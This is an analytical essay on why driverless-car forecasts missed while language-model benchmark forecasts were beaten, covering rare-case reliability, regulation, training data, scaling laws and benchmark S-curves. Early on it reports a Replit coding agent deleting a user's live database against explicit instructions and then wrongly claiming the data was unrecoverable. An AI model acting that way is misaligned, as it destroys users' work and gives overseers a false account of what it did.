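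Christiano, who lost his bets on robotaxis, has argued against drawing a general lesson about reliability from cars. He says driving is unusual even among human jobs, because most of it is easy and the main thing is to avoid mistakes in the few hard moments. Software engineers can write tests, think for as long as they like and check their work, whereas drivers make a long series of snap judgements. He thinks that in most jobs the exceptional moments are more often chances to achieve something than to do damage. He does accept the weaker lesson that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than outsiders guess from test scores, and he expects it to hold throughout machine learning.

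The objection is strong for a chatbot that only writes answers, but weaker for a language system that can act. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. It then wrongly wrote that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. Other mistakes cannot be undone. Karpathy's example is a security hole in commercial software that leaks millions of people's Social Security numbers, and he thinks that production code, unlike a hobby project, needs its own long march of nines.

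A narrower version of Christiano's point is consistent with these cases. Systems take longer to deploy when their worst mistakes are harmful and hard to reverse, and language models could start with tasks where mistakes did little harm and were easy to fix. Cars had less choice about where to start, but some wheeled robots could also begin with low-risk work. Starship, which runs small delivery robots along pavements at low speed, said it had made more than 2.5 million deliveries by January 2022, before Cruise had charged for its first driverless ride. Part of the reason is that pavements are simpler than roads, but a robot is also much easier to release if it can stop abruptly without endangering anyone.

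### Was driving harder than it looked all along?

Another account puts less weight on danger. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines could match adults at intelligence tests or board games far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The usual explanation for this, known as Moravec's paradox, is that evolution refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so we do both without noticing how much work is involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we find it hard because we are bad at it. On this view driving was always one of the harder problems in AI, and forecasters underestimated it because driving came easily to them. Christiano thinks driving could well be as hard for a machine as being an engineer or a scientist.

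Laundry folding is evidence for Moravec's explanation. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker by about 2021, and they were wrong. Rare dangers can't explain that error, because a dropped shirt hurts nobody and the robot can pick it up and try again.

Driving fits his argument less well. If seeing and reacting were the main obstacle, ordinary traffic should have been the hard part, but Google's cars were managing long stretches of it by 2010. The remaining problems were unusual scenes, such as a woman wheeling a bicycle or a lane closed in an unfamiliar way, most of which a child can understand. Human drivers have never practised most rare situations either, and they average one death per 92 million miles even though few of them ever drive one million. So machines have many rare situations to learn separately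 partly because they lack the general understanding that people use in both familiar and strange scenes.

Moravec's account explains both why people thought driving was nearly solved and why they thought competition mathematics, which is hard for nearly everyone, was far off. The long tail explains only the driving forecasts. But Moravec's paradox fits some of the language record badly, because people also hold conversations without effort, and machines could do that before they could fold a shirt. The paradox also gives no dates. A forecaster who took Moravec seriously in 2010 would have predicted driverless taxis later than the industry did, and would probably have been more accurate, but could not have used the paradox to choose between 2020 and 2050.

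## Did regulation delay driverless cars?

When Musk forecast that Tesla's software would work everywhere in 2027, he added that regulators would decide when people could use it. People in the industry have long blamed regulation, and Agrawal and colleagues report that many of them considered it the largest barrier to mass deployment.

Each American state wrote its own rules for driverless cars, so comparing states can test whether regulation caused the delay. Arizona, Texas and Florida required little of driverless-car companies, while California set up a permit system. If regulation was the main cause, driverless taxis should have spread through the permissive states years before they reached California.

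### What a driverless service needed permission for

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, a division that stops making sense when the vehicle drives itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* (2021) lists this division of authority among the disagreements that kept Congress from passing a law on autonomous vehicles.

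Carmakers certify that their own models meet federal safety standards, and no agency approves a model before it goes on sale. The standards cover brakes, lights and mirrors but not how well a computer drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was still developing the first standards of that kind in the second half of 2026, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. So a company that added its driving system to an ordinary car and kept the steering wheel and pedals needed no federal permission.

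The standards did make it harder to remove the controls, because they were written for cars with drivers. They require a gear display that the driver can see, a windscreen that wipers can clear, and a tyre label on the driver's side. In 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping or rewording these rules for vehicles without manual controls, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

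A manufacturer can get an exemption to sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year if it shows that they are as safe as compliant ones and that the exemption serves the public interest. In NHTSA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Streamlines Exemption Process*, Duffy agreed with critics that the process had taken years. Nuro, a maker of small delivery robots, received the first exemption for an automated vehicle in February 2020. General Motors tried for more than two years to get one for Cruise and gave up, according to The Verge Today. Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheel, applied in September 2025 and got permission about a year later. Until then it operated under a separate programme that did not let it charge, so its early rides were free.

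The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year would severely limit anyone trying to fill cities with vehicles that have no steering wheel, since reaching a million would take 400 years. But it explains few of the missed dates. The million robotaxis Musk forecast for 2020 were to be Teslas with steering wheels that customers had already bought, and Waymo's whole fleet was still only about 1,800 cars in August 2025.

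Congress tried to change these rules in 2017. That September the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. The bill would have raised the cap and, as Insurance Journal (2017) reported, stopped states from setting their own rules on the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles. A Senate committee approved a different bill in November, but the full Senate never voted on it because some senators objected to overriding state law and to exempting so many vehicles. There was no comprehensive bill in the next Congress.

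A new SELF DRIVE Act passed a House panel in February 2026 by 12 votes to 11. One of its two sponsors had withdrawn her support and voted against it, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. By June another House committee, which has no authority over car safety, had approved national rules for driverless trucks. Congress had still not passed a law on driverless cars, but the lack of one did not prohibit anyone from operating them.

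### California's two agencies

California passed a law in 2012 that allowed testing of self-driving cars with a driver, and the testing rules followed in 2014. In April 2018 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began to accept applications to test and deploy cars with nobody at the wheel. A company tells the DMV which roads, areas and conditions it built the car for, and the department issues a permit if it is satisfied that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The company needs another approval to expand to a new area.

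The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates firms that carry passengers for hire, decides whether Waymo may collect fares. It requires a passenger safety plan that explains, for example, how riders will find the right car and what staff will do if a hostile person approaches the car. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of Waymo's requests.

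| Area | Filed with the CPUC | Approved | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 8 months |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 6 weeks |
| San José and nearby | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 8 weeks |
| More of northern and southern California | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 6½ months |

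The last of these waits probably held up a launch. When the DMV approved the expansion in November 2025, Waymo said it would welcome its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, according to CBS News. It launched there on 1 September, 18 days after the CPUC's approval, so the permit system delayed it by perhaps two months against its own plan. But Waymo had taken ten weeks to file its request, and it launched on the same day in Tampa, although Florida had no equivalent procedure.

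California regulators also limited cities' power over the companies. San Francisco asked the CPUC to impose safety requirements before granting the 2023 approvals, according to the city attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The CPUC let both Waymo and Cruise expand anyway. It had already refused to give cities a veto when San Diego's transit agency argued in 2026 that cities should have a say in whether robotaxis come to them, citing the San Francisco blackout. CPUC staff replied that this was a policy question outside the approval process.

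### Where driverless taxis appeared first

| State | Driverless cars legal | First driverless taxi rides for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2018 at the latest | October 2020, Waymo around Phoenix |
| California | April 2018, with a permit | 2022, Cruise in San Francisco |
| Texas | 2017 | End of 2022, Cruise in Austin |
| Florida | 2019 at the latest | Early 2026, Waymo in Miami |

No reasonable definition of a driverless service puts Florida or Texas years ahead of California. Florida's first service came more than three years after San Francisco's. The exact dates depend a little on what counts as a service, because Waymo began carrying selected riders around Phoenix without a driver in 2019, and Cruise took its early riders from a waiting list.

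Arizona is the only state that fits the theory, and it led California by somewhat under two years. Some of that lead was probably due to the rules. The CPUC did not decide how to let companies charge for rides in autonomous cars until November 2020, a month after Waymo had opened in Phoenix. But Phoenix also has dry weather and wide suburban streets, which would have made it a sensible place to start under any law. And Waymo had a permit to test without a driver in California by November 2018 (Billington, *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*, 2018), but the public could not take a driverless taxi anywhere in the state until more than three years later.

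Even if California's rules caused the whole gap, they delayed driverless cars by only about two years. Something else must explain the rest of the delay, because Arizona allowed driverless cars throughout. Google and Cruise still missed their launch dates there, as they did everywhere else.

Tesla is an even cleaner test of whether regulation caused the delays. Texas allowed driverless cars from 2017, and Tesla moved its headquarters there in 2021. But the company kept missing its promised dates for driverless cars, and at the start of 2026 its robotaxis in Austin still carried a safety monitor, which Texas law did not require.

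Freeways allow the same comparison within a single state. Arizona's rules did not bar Waymo from carrying passengers on freeways, yet Waymo did not offer the public freeway rides until November 2025, five years after it opened in Phoenix (James, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*, 2025).

The comparison is imperfect because companies don't choose a city by its laws alone. Cruise had its engineers in San Francisco and accepted the paperwork to run its cars there, and a company with one working service can open only a limited number of others at once. Florida may have come late because of its rain or its distance from the companies' headquarters. So the order of launches can't prove that rules had no effect, but it does show that the companies did not treat them as the deciding factor.

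Developers behaved differently with trucks. FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* reports that California barred driverless vehicles of more than 10,001 pounds until 28 April 2026, after years in which trade unions backed bills to restrict them. The truck developer Aurora went to Texas, where it had been testing since 2025, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). Aurora's move is what we would expect if regulation was the obstacle. New York may be a similar case for taxis, since state law required a human at the wheel throughout the years when the forecasts were made, which ruled out a driverless service however good the cars were.

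### A permissive law in Germany

Germany passed a national law in 2021 that allowed Level 4 vehicles in regular service on public roads, something the U.S. Congress had failed to do in 2017. Under the German law, a federal authority approves the vehicle, a state authority approves the operating area, and a person must supervise the vehicle remotely. At the end of 2024, no company was running a driverless taxi service for the German public.

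Germany's case is some evidence that a clear national law is not enough to produce a driverless service. The comparison with Arizona is imperfect, because Germany requires more approvals and no German company was as far along as Waymo. But the lack of such a company somewhat supports the argument that technology was the first constraint.

### When regulators stopped a service

In August 2023, a few days after the CPUC allowed Cruise to run paid rides around the clock, Cruise's cars began blocking emergency crews and stalling at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could formally only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet instead. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes these events and what followed the October crash in which a Cruise car dragged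 a pedestrian.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave two main grounds: the cars were not safe for the public, and the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV's order, Cruise had not disclosed at a meeting the day after the crash that its car had tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The order applied only in California, but within days Cruise grounded its driverless cars in every state, as Hull and Welch reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (2023).

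The suspension ended Cruise's driverless taxi rides in California, because the company never got its permit back. But it is hard to call the suspension a cause of delay. Waymo kept operating in the same city, under the same two agencies, before and after it. The difference between the companies was the crash and how Cruise reported it. The suspension also came four years after the date Cruise had set for a launch at scale, so it can't explain why the company missed that date. It may have hastened the end of a business that was already losing millions of dollars a day.

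The case that a regulator delayed Pony.ai is stronger. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign because a tiny rounding error had made the software switch itself off, and the DMV withdrew the company's permit. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately, and NHTSA considered the fix sufficient for the three cars affected. California did not restore the permit until late 2022, and then required a safety driver. The company has since left the state and now operates in China, though it may well have moved there even if it had kept its permit.

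In April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that gave it more precise tools. It can now restrict a company's fleet size, hours or area, or require a person in the car. On 11 November it banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly drove into construction zones, but let them keep operating on city streets. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the department called the incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that restrictions and corrections had already followed similar incidents in May.

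Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had reported more than a dozen incursions to the federal government in June. The simplest reading is that the ban and the pause both responded to the same unreliable behaviour around roadworks. If Waymo had thought its cars were ready and California was mistaken, it would have had good reason to keep offering freeway rides elsewhere, though it may have feared bad publicity or action by other regulators.

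### The case against a patchwork

The industry has a stronger argument about investment than about particular permits. Developing a driverless car costs billions before it earns any fares, and investors will fund it only if they expect a national market. If every state can set and change its own rules, nobody can be sure how large that market will be. In one small example from Agrawal and colleagues, Michigan requires special licence plates for automated vehicles and Virginia does not. They also think these inconsistencies made it harder for companies to put dates on their plans.

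Jeff Farrah, head of the industry's trade association, said the 2026 SELF DRIVE Act would bring the "regulatory certainty" that companies need to expand nationwide, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. NHTSA also says the regulatory patchwork has stifled innovation for years.

The industry attracted heavy investment despite regulation, and had spent about $100 billion by 2022. At the peak, 58 companies held Californian permits to test with a driver. By June 2026 that number had fallen to 36, and only six companies had a permit to test without one. Differing state laws burden a company that wants to operate in many states, but almost no company had a working driverless service in even one.

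Waymo's growth in 2026 is the hardest fact to reconcile with the patchwork argument. By Potter's count, it expanded from five metropolitan areas to 15 while the federal bill was still stuck in the House. California's requirements also seem achievable. Since April, a developer of ordinary-sized cars has had to log 50,000 test miles with a driver before it can apply to run without one. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would cover that distance in less than a day. Farrah himself called the new rules a "clear, workable path", according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

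Weak regulation may also have caused delay. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, federal investigators blamed the company's poor safety culture and gaps in state and federal oversight. The Congressional Research Service judged that the death slowed the whole industry. Public distrust is another effect of weak regulation. In a 2026 poll by a safety campaign group, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The group favours such requirements, which is a reason to treat its poll with some caution.

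The argument for national rules will probably get stronger as the fleets grow. Forecasts that a tenth of American vehicles would drive themselves by 2030 depended on every state, including ones like New York, and on far more than 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels. But these limits affect a company only once it has a car that works in one city.

### Language models needed no permit

No country required OpenAI to get permission before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Later laws mostly regulate companies whose models are already in use. Italy's data-protection authority got OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and since August 2025 it has required makers of general-purpose models to document them, and makers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks as well. A 2025 California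 law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. None of these laws requires a company to get a licence before it releases a chatbot.

In the United States, the dispute over differing state laws has spread from driverless cars to AI in general. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

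This freedom helps explain why ChatGPT reached so many people so quickly. A rule like California's, with a separate approval for each new use, would have slowed it down. But the difference in regulation between ChatGPT and driverless cars was smaller than this suggests. For most of the forecast period, a company could put a driverless car with a steering wheel on Texas roads with little more than insurance, registration and a way to record its trips, yet for years no taxi company did.

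The freedom to release products also does not explain the language forecasts that missed by the most. Those forecasts were about test scores, and a laboratory needs no permit to run a model on mathematics problems. If every government had banned chatbots in 2021, Minerva could still have solved half of the MATH benchmark in June 2022, and the forecasts would have been just as wrong.

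## Did plentiful data explain the difference?

Google trained Minerva on billions of words of mathematics that were already online, while Waymo had to put cars and paid drivers on the road to collect examples of good driving. If AI systems improve mainly by learning from examples, this difference might explain why language models beat their forecasts and driverless cars missed theirs.

### Learning from text that already exists

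Any text can train a language model without being labeled first, because the model's prediction of each next word can be scored against the word that appears in the text.

Researchers measure the error by the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A model that typically gives the right token a 10% chance has a loss of 2.30, and one that gives it a 20% chance has a loss of 1.61.

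Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as researchers add text, computing or parameters, which are the network's adjustable weights. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. For a model with *N* parameters and enough text, the curve is a power law:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ *N*)^0.076

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, whether the model starts small or large. By this formula, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest in the study, has a loss of 2.30, and a model with 175 billion, the size of GPT-3, has a loss of 1.60. So a model more than a hundred times as big gives the right word about twice the probability. The returns diminish, but a laboratory could estimate them before paying for the larger model.

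Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that laboratories had been using too little text for the size of their models. Their formula treats the two shortages separately:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

Here *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can be sure what a writer will put next. The researchers fitted the other constants to their results. With ten times the computing, Kaplan's group would have made the model about 5.5 times as big and used 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann's group would have multiplied both by about 3.2. Hoffmann's group attributed the disagreement partly to the small models that Kaplan's group had used and partly to its use of the same training schedule for every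 model.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compared two models trained with the same computing budget. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on the MMLU benchmark, a gain that came from training a smaller model on more existing text.

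A forecaster in August 2021 could have concluded from Kaplan's paper that next-word prediction would keep improving. But the paper's formula predicts only loss, so forecasters had to guess how a lower loss would affect scores in competition mathematics.

### How MATH scores went from 7% to 50%

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google built Minerva. Google took PaLM, a general language model it had already trained in three sizes, and continued its training on a collection that included 38.5 billion tokens of technical text. A little over half of that text came from scientific papers and the rest from web pages with formulas, which the team cleaned while keeping the formulas intact.

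During testing, the researchers showed the model four worked solutions before each problem, so that it wrote out its steps before giving an answer. They also had the largest model solve each problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer. This majority voting works because a problem usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones, so the right answer can be the most common even if the model reaches it in only a third of its attempts. Unlike simple retrying, it doesn't require anyone to recognise the correct solution.

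| Parameters | PaLM, general text | Minerva, with mathematical text | Minerva with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Increasing model size alone helped little. PaLM's largest version had more than 60 times the parameters of its smallest, but it scored less than two percentage points above the 6.9% record of 2021. The researchers who built the MATH benchmark had doubted that scale would be enough, and on this evidence they were right. Training on mathematical text helped much more, since even the smallest Minerva outscored the largest PaLM. Voting added 11 to 17 points without further training. The table does not show how much the written steps contributed, because the Minerva researchers did not run the same models without them.

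The largest single gain for the biggest model, about 25 points, therefore came with text that mathematicians and scientists had written for other purposes. That supports plentiful data as an explanation for why progress was fast, but it explains less well why the forecasts were wrong. Most of the papers and web pages were public in August 2021, and researchers had already improved code-writing models by training them on specialised text, so the forecasters could have known about the data. They did not foresee how much it would help, or that one team would combine it with a very large model, written steps and voting within ten months.

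### The next 18 points

In July 2022 Steinhardt listed improvements that might raise the MATH record further. By June 2023 a version of GPT-4 had raised the record from 50.3% to 69.6%. He estimated where the gain came from in *AI forecasting two years in*.

| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Training on the model's own correct step-by-step solutions | +8 |
| A larger model than Minerva | +5 |
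| A better balance between model size and text, as Hoffmann's group recommended | +4 |
| More text in general training | +2 |
| Less specialised mathematical text than Minerva had | −1 |

These are rough guesses that add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual rise of 19. Nobody checked them by retraining GPT-4 without each ingredient.

Steinhardt forgot to account for the extra text in general training. He estimated what a bigger model would gain from the same data, although companies normally increase both together. He also overlooked that a new model could be worse in some respect. GPT-4, for example, received 1.5 billion tokens of extra mathematical training, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. These omissions did little harm that year, since his median forecast was still slightly too high. But projecting growth in one factor while holding the others fixed pushes forecasts down,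 because several factors usually improve at once. Most of the improvements on his list arrived, though he had expected only some of them to.

The 8-point gain came from a step that OpenAI's researchers had not intended as an improvement. They had the model write solutions to practice problems, then trained it on the ones that reached the right answer so that later solutions would have a consistent layout. Steinhardt thinks this also made the model better at mathematics, as a similar method had done on easier problems. If he is right, the model itself wrote the most valuable new text, and a program could check that text because each problem had a known answer.

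### Why a mile of driving teaches less

Waymo's researchers train driving models in much the same way as language models. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that receives five seconds of traffic and predicts the next eleven. It picks each movement from a fixed set of small displacements, as a language model picks words from a vocabulary. As with text, a traffic recording supplies the correct answers for training, because it shows what everybody did next.

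Driving recordings are much more expensive than text. The study used 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, which took 447,000 hours, or more than 220 years of full-time work. The researchers left out every mile the software had driven because they wanted good human examples.

Most of those miles are also uneventful. At the average American rate, 5.6 million miles would include only about eleven reported crashes. Baniodeh and colleagues say that driving straight and similar behaviour dominates the data. They cite an earlier experiment in which adding more unusual scenes significantly improved a driving model, so the mix of scenes matters as well as the number of miles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that, in video generally, a single frame conveys less meaning than a paragraph of text.

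A recording also cannot show what would have happened if the driver had done something else. If a driver slows down and a cyclist pulls out in front, the recording does not show whether the cyclist would have waited had the car kept its speed. Software that imitates the driver will also drift slightly from the recorded path, and within a few seconds it may face a situation that no recorded driver was in. In mathematics, a model can try a different solution and a program can check it. A driving system needs a simulator to do this, and the simulator has to predict how other people would react.

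The last difference is the computer each system runs on. A company can spread a language model over many chips in a data centre and let it work for minutes. A car has to choose an action about ten times a second with the hardware it carries. Tesla's engineers aimed to keep their driving computer to about 100 watts, at which it would use less than 2% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery in ten hours. A computer with a hundred times as many of the same chips would drain that battery by itself in five and a half hours.

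### Scaling laws for driving

Forecasters of the 2010s had no scaling law for driving. Baniodeh and colleagues looked for one by training 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters. The loss fell as a power law in training compute, as it does for language models. With ten times the compute, the best results came from a model about 4.3 times as big, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) also reports that larger models predict traffic better if they have enough data.

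Baniodeh's group then tested the models in a simulator, where some of the other road users reacted to the car. In each 30-second scene, the software generated 128 possible paths and chose the one closest on average to all the others, with an adjustment for making progress, a method much like Minerva's voting. The more computing the researchers had used to train a model, the less often it failed. This result was useful because earlier studies had often found that models which predicted recordings well did not drive well in simulation.

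The failure measure is a limited guide to safety because a scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or if it travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The curves also fitted better with a constant added, which would mean that more computing cannot reduce the error below a certain floor. The researchers suspect that this floor comes mainly from too little data, overlapping examples and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models. It could also come from real unpredictability in how people drive.

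For the same amount of training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed many more examples. The researchers think one reason may be that models need more data to learn the less common kinds of driving. This suggests that planning is limited more by the supply of useful miles than by the car's computer. That computer must also run the software that interprets cameras and other sensors, which the study did not cover.

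So self-driving systems and language models learn from examples in similar ways. Self-driving stalled even though more data still helped, because each new driving example cost more to collect and improved the system less than a new example of text improved a language model.

### Tesla had the miles

If the quantity of driving data decided who succeeded, Tesla should have beaten Waymo. *Tesla Has 2 Million Mobile Cameras* (Sirois, 2026) describes Tesla customers' cars as a global fleet that sends video to the company's training computers. A million cars each driving 10,000 miles a year would cover ten billion miles annually, roughly 1,800 times the distance in Waymo's study, though Tesla probably trains on only a small part of that video.

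Tesla's robotaxis had nevertheless driven only about 380,000 unsupervised miles by July 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Waymo's total was then more than 700 times as large. In October, Musk declared that the race "was never a real contest" after Tesla's cars drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week, compared with Waymo's weekly average of 406,000. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that this compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's spring average in a single city. Nationwide, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring, while Tesla's best week was 558,000.

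One reason the extra miles were not enough is that people were supervising them. When a driver takes over before a mistake, the recording shows that the driver was worried but not what the car would have done. Waymo's head of AI foundations made a related argument in August 2026, when he called improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). He argued that neither billions of simulated miles nor millions of supervised ones can replace driving with no human on board. Waymo has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its service did open years before Tesla's.

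Tesla's slower progress doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the companies differed in other ways. Waymo's cars use laser sensors and radar as well as cameras, and they drive in areas the company has mapped. Tesla relies on cameras alone and wanted software that would work on any road. With Waymo's sensors and limited territory, Tesla might have had enough data much sooner. Still, the comparison shows that a launch date can't be forecast from miles collected alone, which was tempting to do when Tesla's fleet was growing quickly.

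### Is the data gap closing?

Driving data is becoming easier to get. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users and found that the models could still predict how Waymo's own car would move. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two to three miles of demonstration by a safety driver. All the recordings came from Waymo's sensors, so video from ordinary cars might be less useful. But every car on a busy street passes many others, and Waymo's fleet drove 50.7 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026, nine times the distance in the study.

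Tesla's recent growth also suggests that its years of video are beginning to help. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the fleet grew from about a dozen cars in June 2025 to more than 1,300 by December 2026. He notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, and that Tesla's early growth looks much faster. The comparison favors Tesla because it counts Tesla's time only from the opening of its taxi service. Tesla was already promising driverless cars in 2016, and counting from then, it also took about ten years.

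The 10 million may include supervised miles, since Tesla did not specify. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put the unsupervised total at one million in September. Reaching 10 million by 2 December would have required a minimum of nearly 700,000 miles a week, well above Tesla's best week through mid-October. That is possible for a fleet growing this fast, but it would be a steep increase.

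Language models, meanwhile, are using up existing human-written text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, and that training sets will reach that size between 2026 and 2032 if they keep growing at the same rate. Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 14 trillion, so two more increases by the same factor would exceed the supply. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that the largest collections already cover most of the web that software can reach.

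Laboratories can have models write new training text, but the results depend on how they do it. In a small experiment, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) started with only 200 million tokens of real web text and found that adding generated text made a model better at predicting real text. Rare cases are the hardest data to supply for language models, as they are for self-driving cars. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) warns that unrestricted generation can cause model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the rarer kinds of text, and recommends basing the new text closely on human sources.

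The shortage has not yet visibly slowed progress in mathematics, where AI systems reached a perfect Olympiad score in 2026. Generated data works best in mathematics and much of programming, because software can check an answer, a proof or code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the risk of collapse as greater in creative writing, strategic planning and proposing scientific hypotheses, where answers are hard or impossible to verify. Researchers are trying to train separate models to check answers in these areas. Until they succeed, the rise in MATH scores is weak evidence about how fast AI will improve at planning.

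## Did benchmarks mislead the forecasters?

Most of the forecasts about language models were about scores on fixed tests, and these scores don't rise evenly as a model improves. The same improvement can add 14 points or 29, depending on the model's starting score. This may explain some of the surprise at Minerva's jump from about 7% to 50% on the MATH benchmark.

### Why scores on a fixed test trace an S

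The questions on a test differ in difficulty. Usually a few are easy, a few are very hard and most lie in between. A weak model that improves steadily gains only a few questions at first. Then it reaches the crowded middle and gains many, and after that only the hardest are left. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with a formula:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

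*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and α is larger when the questions are closer together in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The formula can be rearranged:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = α(*C* − *D*)

The left side, called the log-odds, is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It rises steadily if capability does. Suppose a model family gains 1.3 in log-odds every year.

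| Year | Log-odds | Score | Line through years 1 and 2 | Line through years 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.6 | 7% | 7% | – |
| 2 | −1.3 | 21% | 21% | – |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 36% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 79% | 50% | 79% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 93% | 65% | 107% |

A straight line drawn through the first two scores gives a forecast that is 28 points too low by year 5, while one that starts in the middle gives a forecast that is 14 points too high and above the maximum possible score. Some entrants in the AI Digest survey for 2025 also forecast impossible scores. According to Epoch AI, their forecasts for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research tasks, were higher than its theoretical maximum of about 1.82.

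Ho and colleagues found some support for the assumption of steady gains. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores and no information about dates, and the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year in a roughly straight line. Their formula assumes an S-shaped curve, though, and a different curve could have made the trend less straight. Progress on single tests is also much less smooth than the average. *EdgeBench* (2026) likewise tracked how AI agents improved over hours of work on 134 tasks, and found that an S-curve fitted the average of all the tasks closely but fitted single tasks much less well.

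### The misses in log-odds

Converting the forecasts into log-odds gives the pace that forecasters expected, whatever part of the curve they started from.

| Benchmark and deadline | Start | Forecast | Result | Expected gain in log-odds | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| MATH, June 2023 | 50.3% | 64.1% | 69.6% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
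| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.1 | 0.5 |

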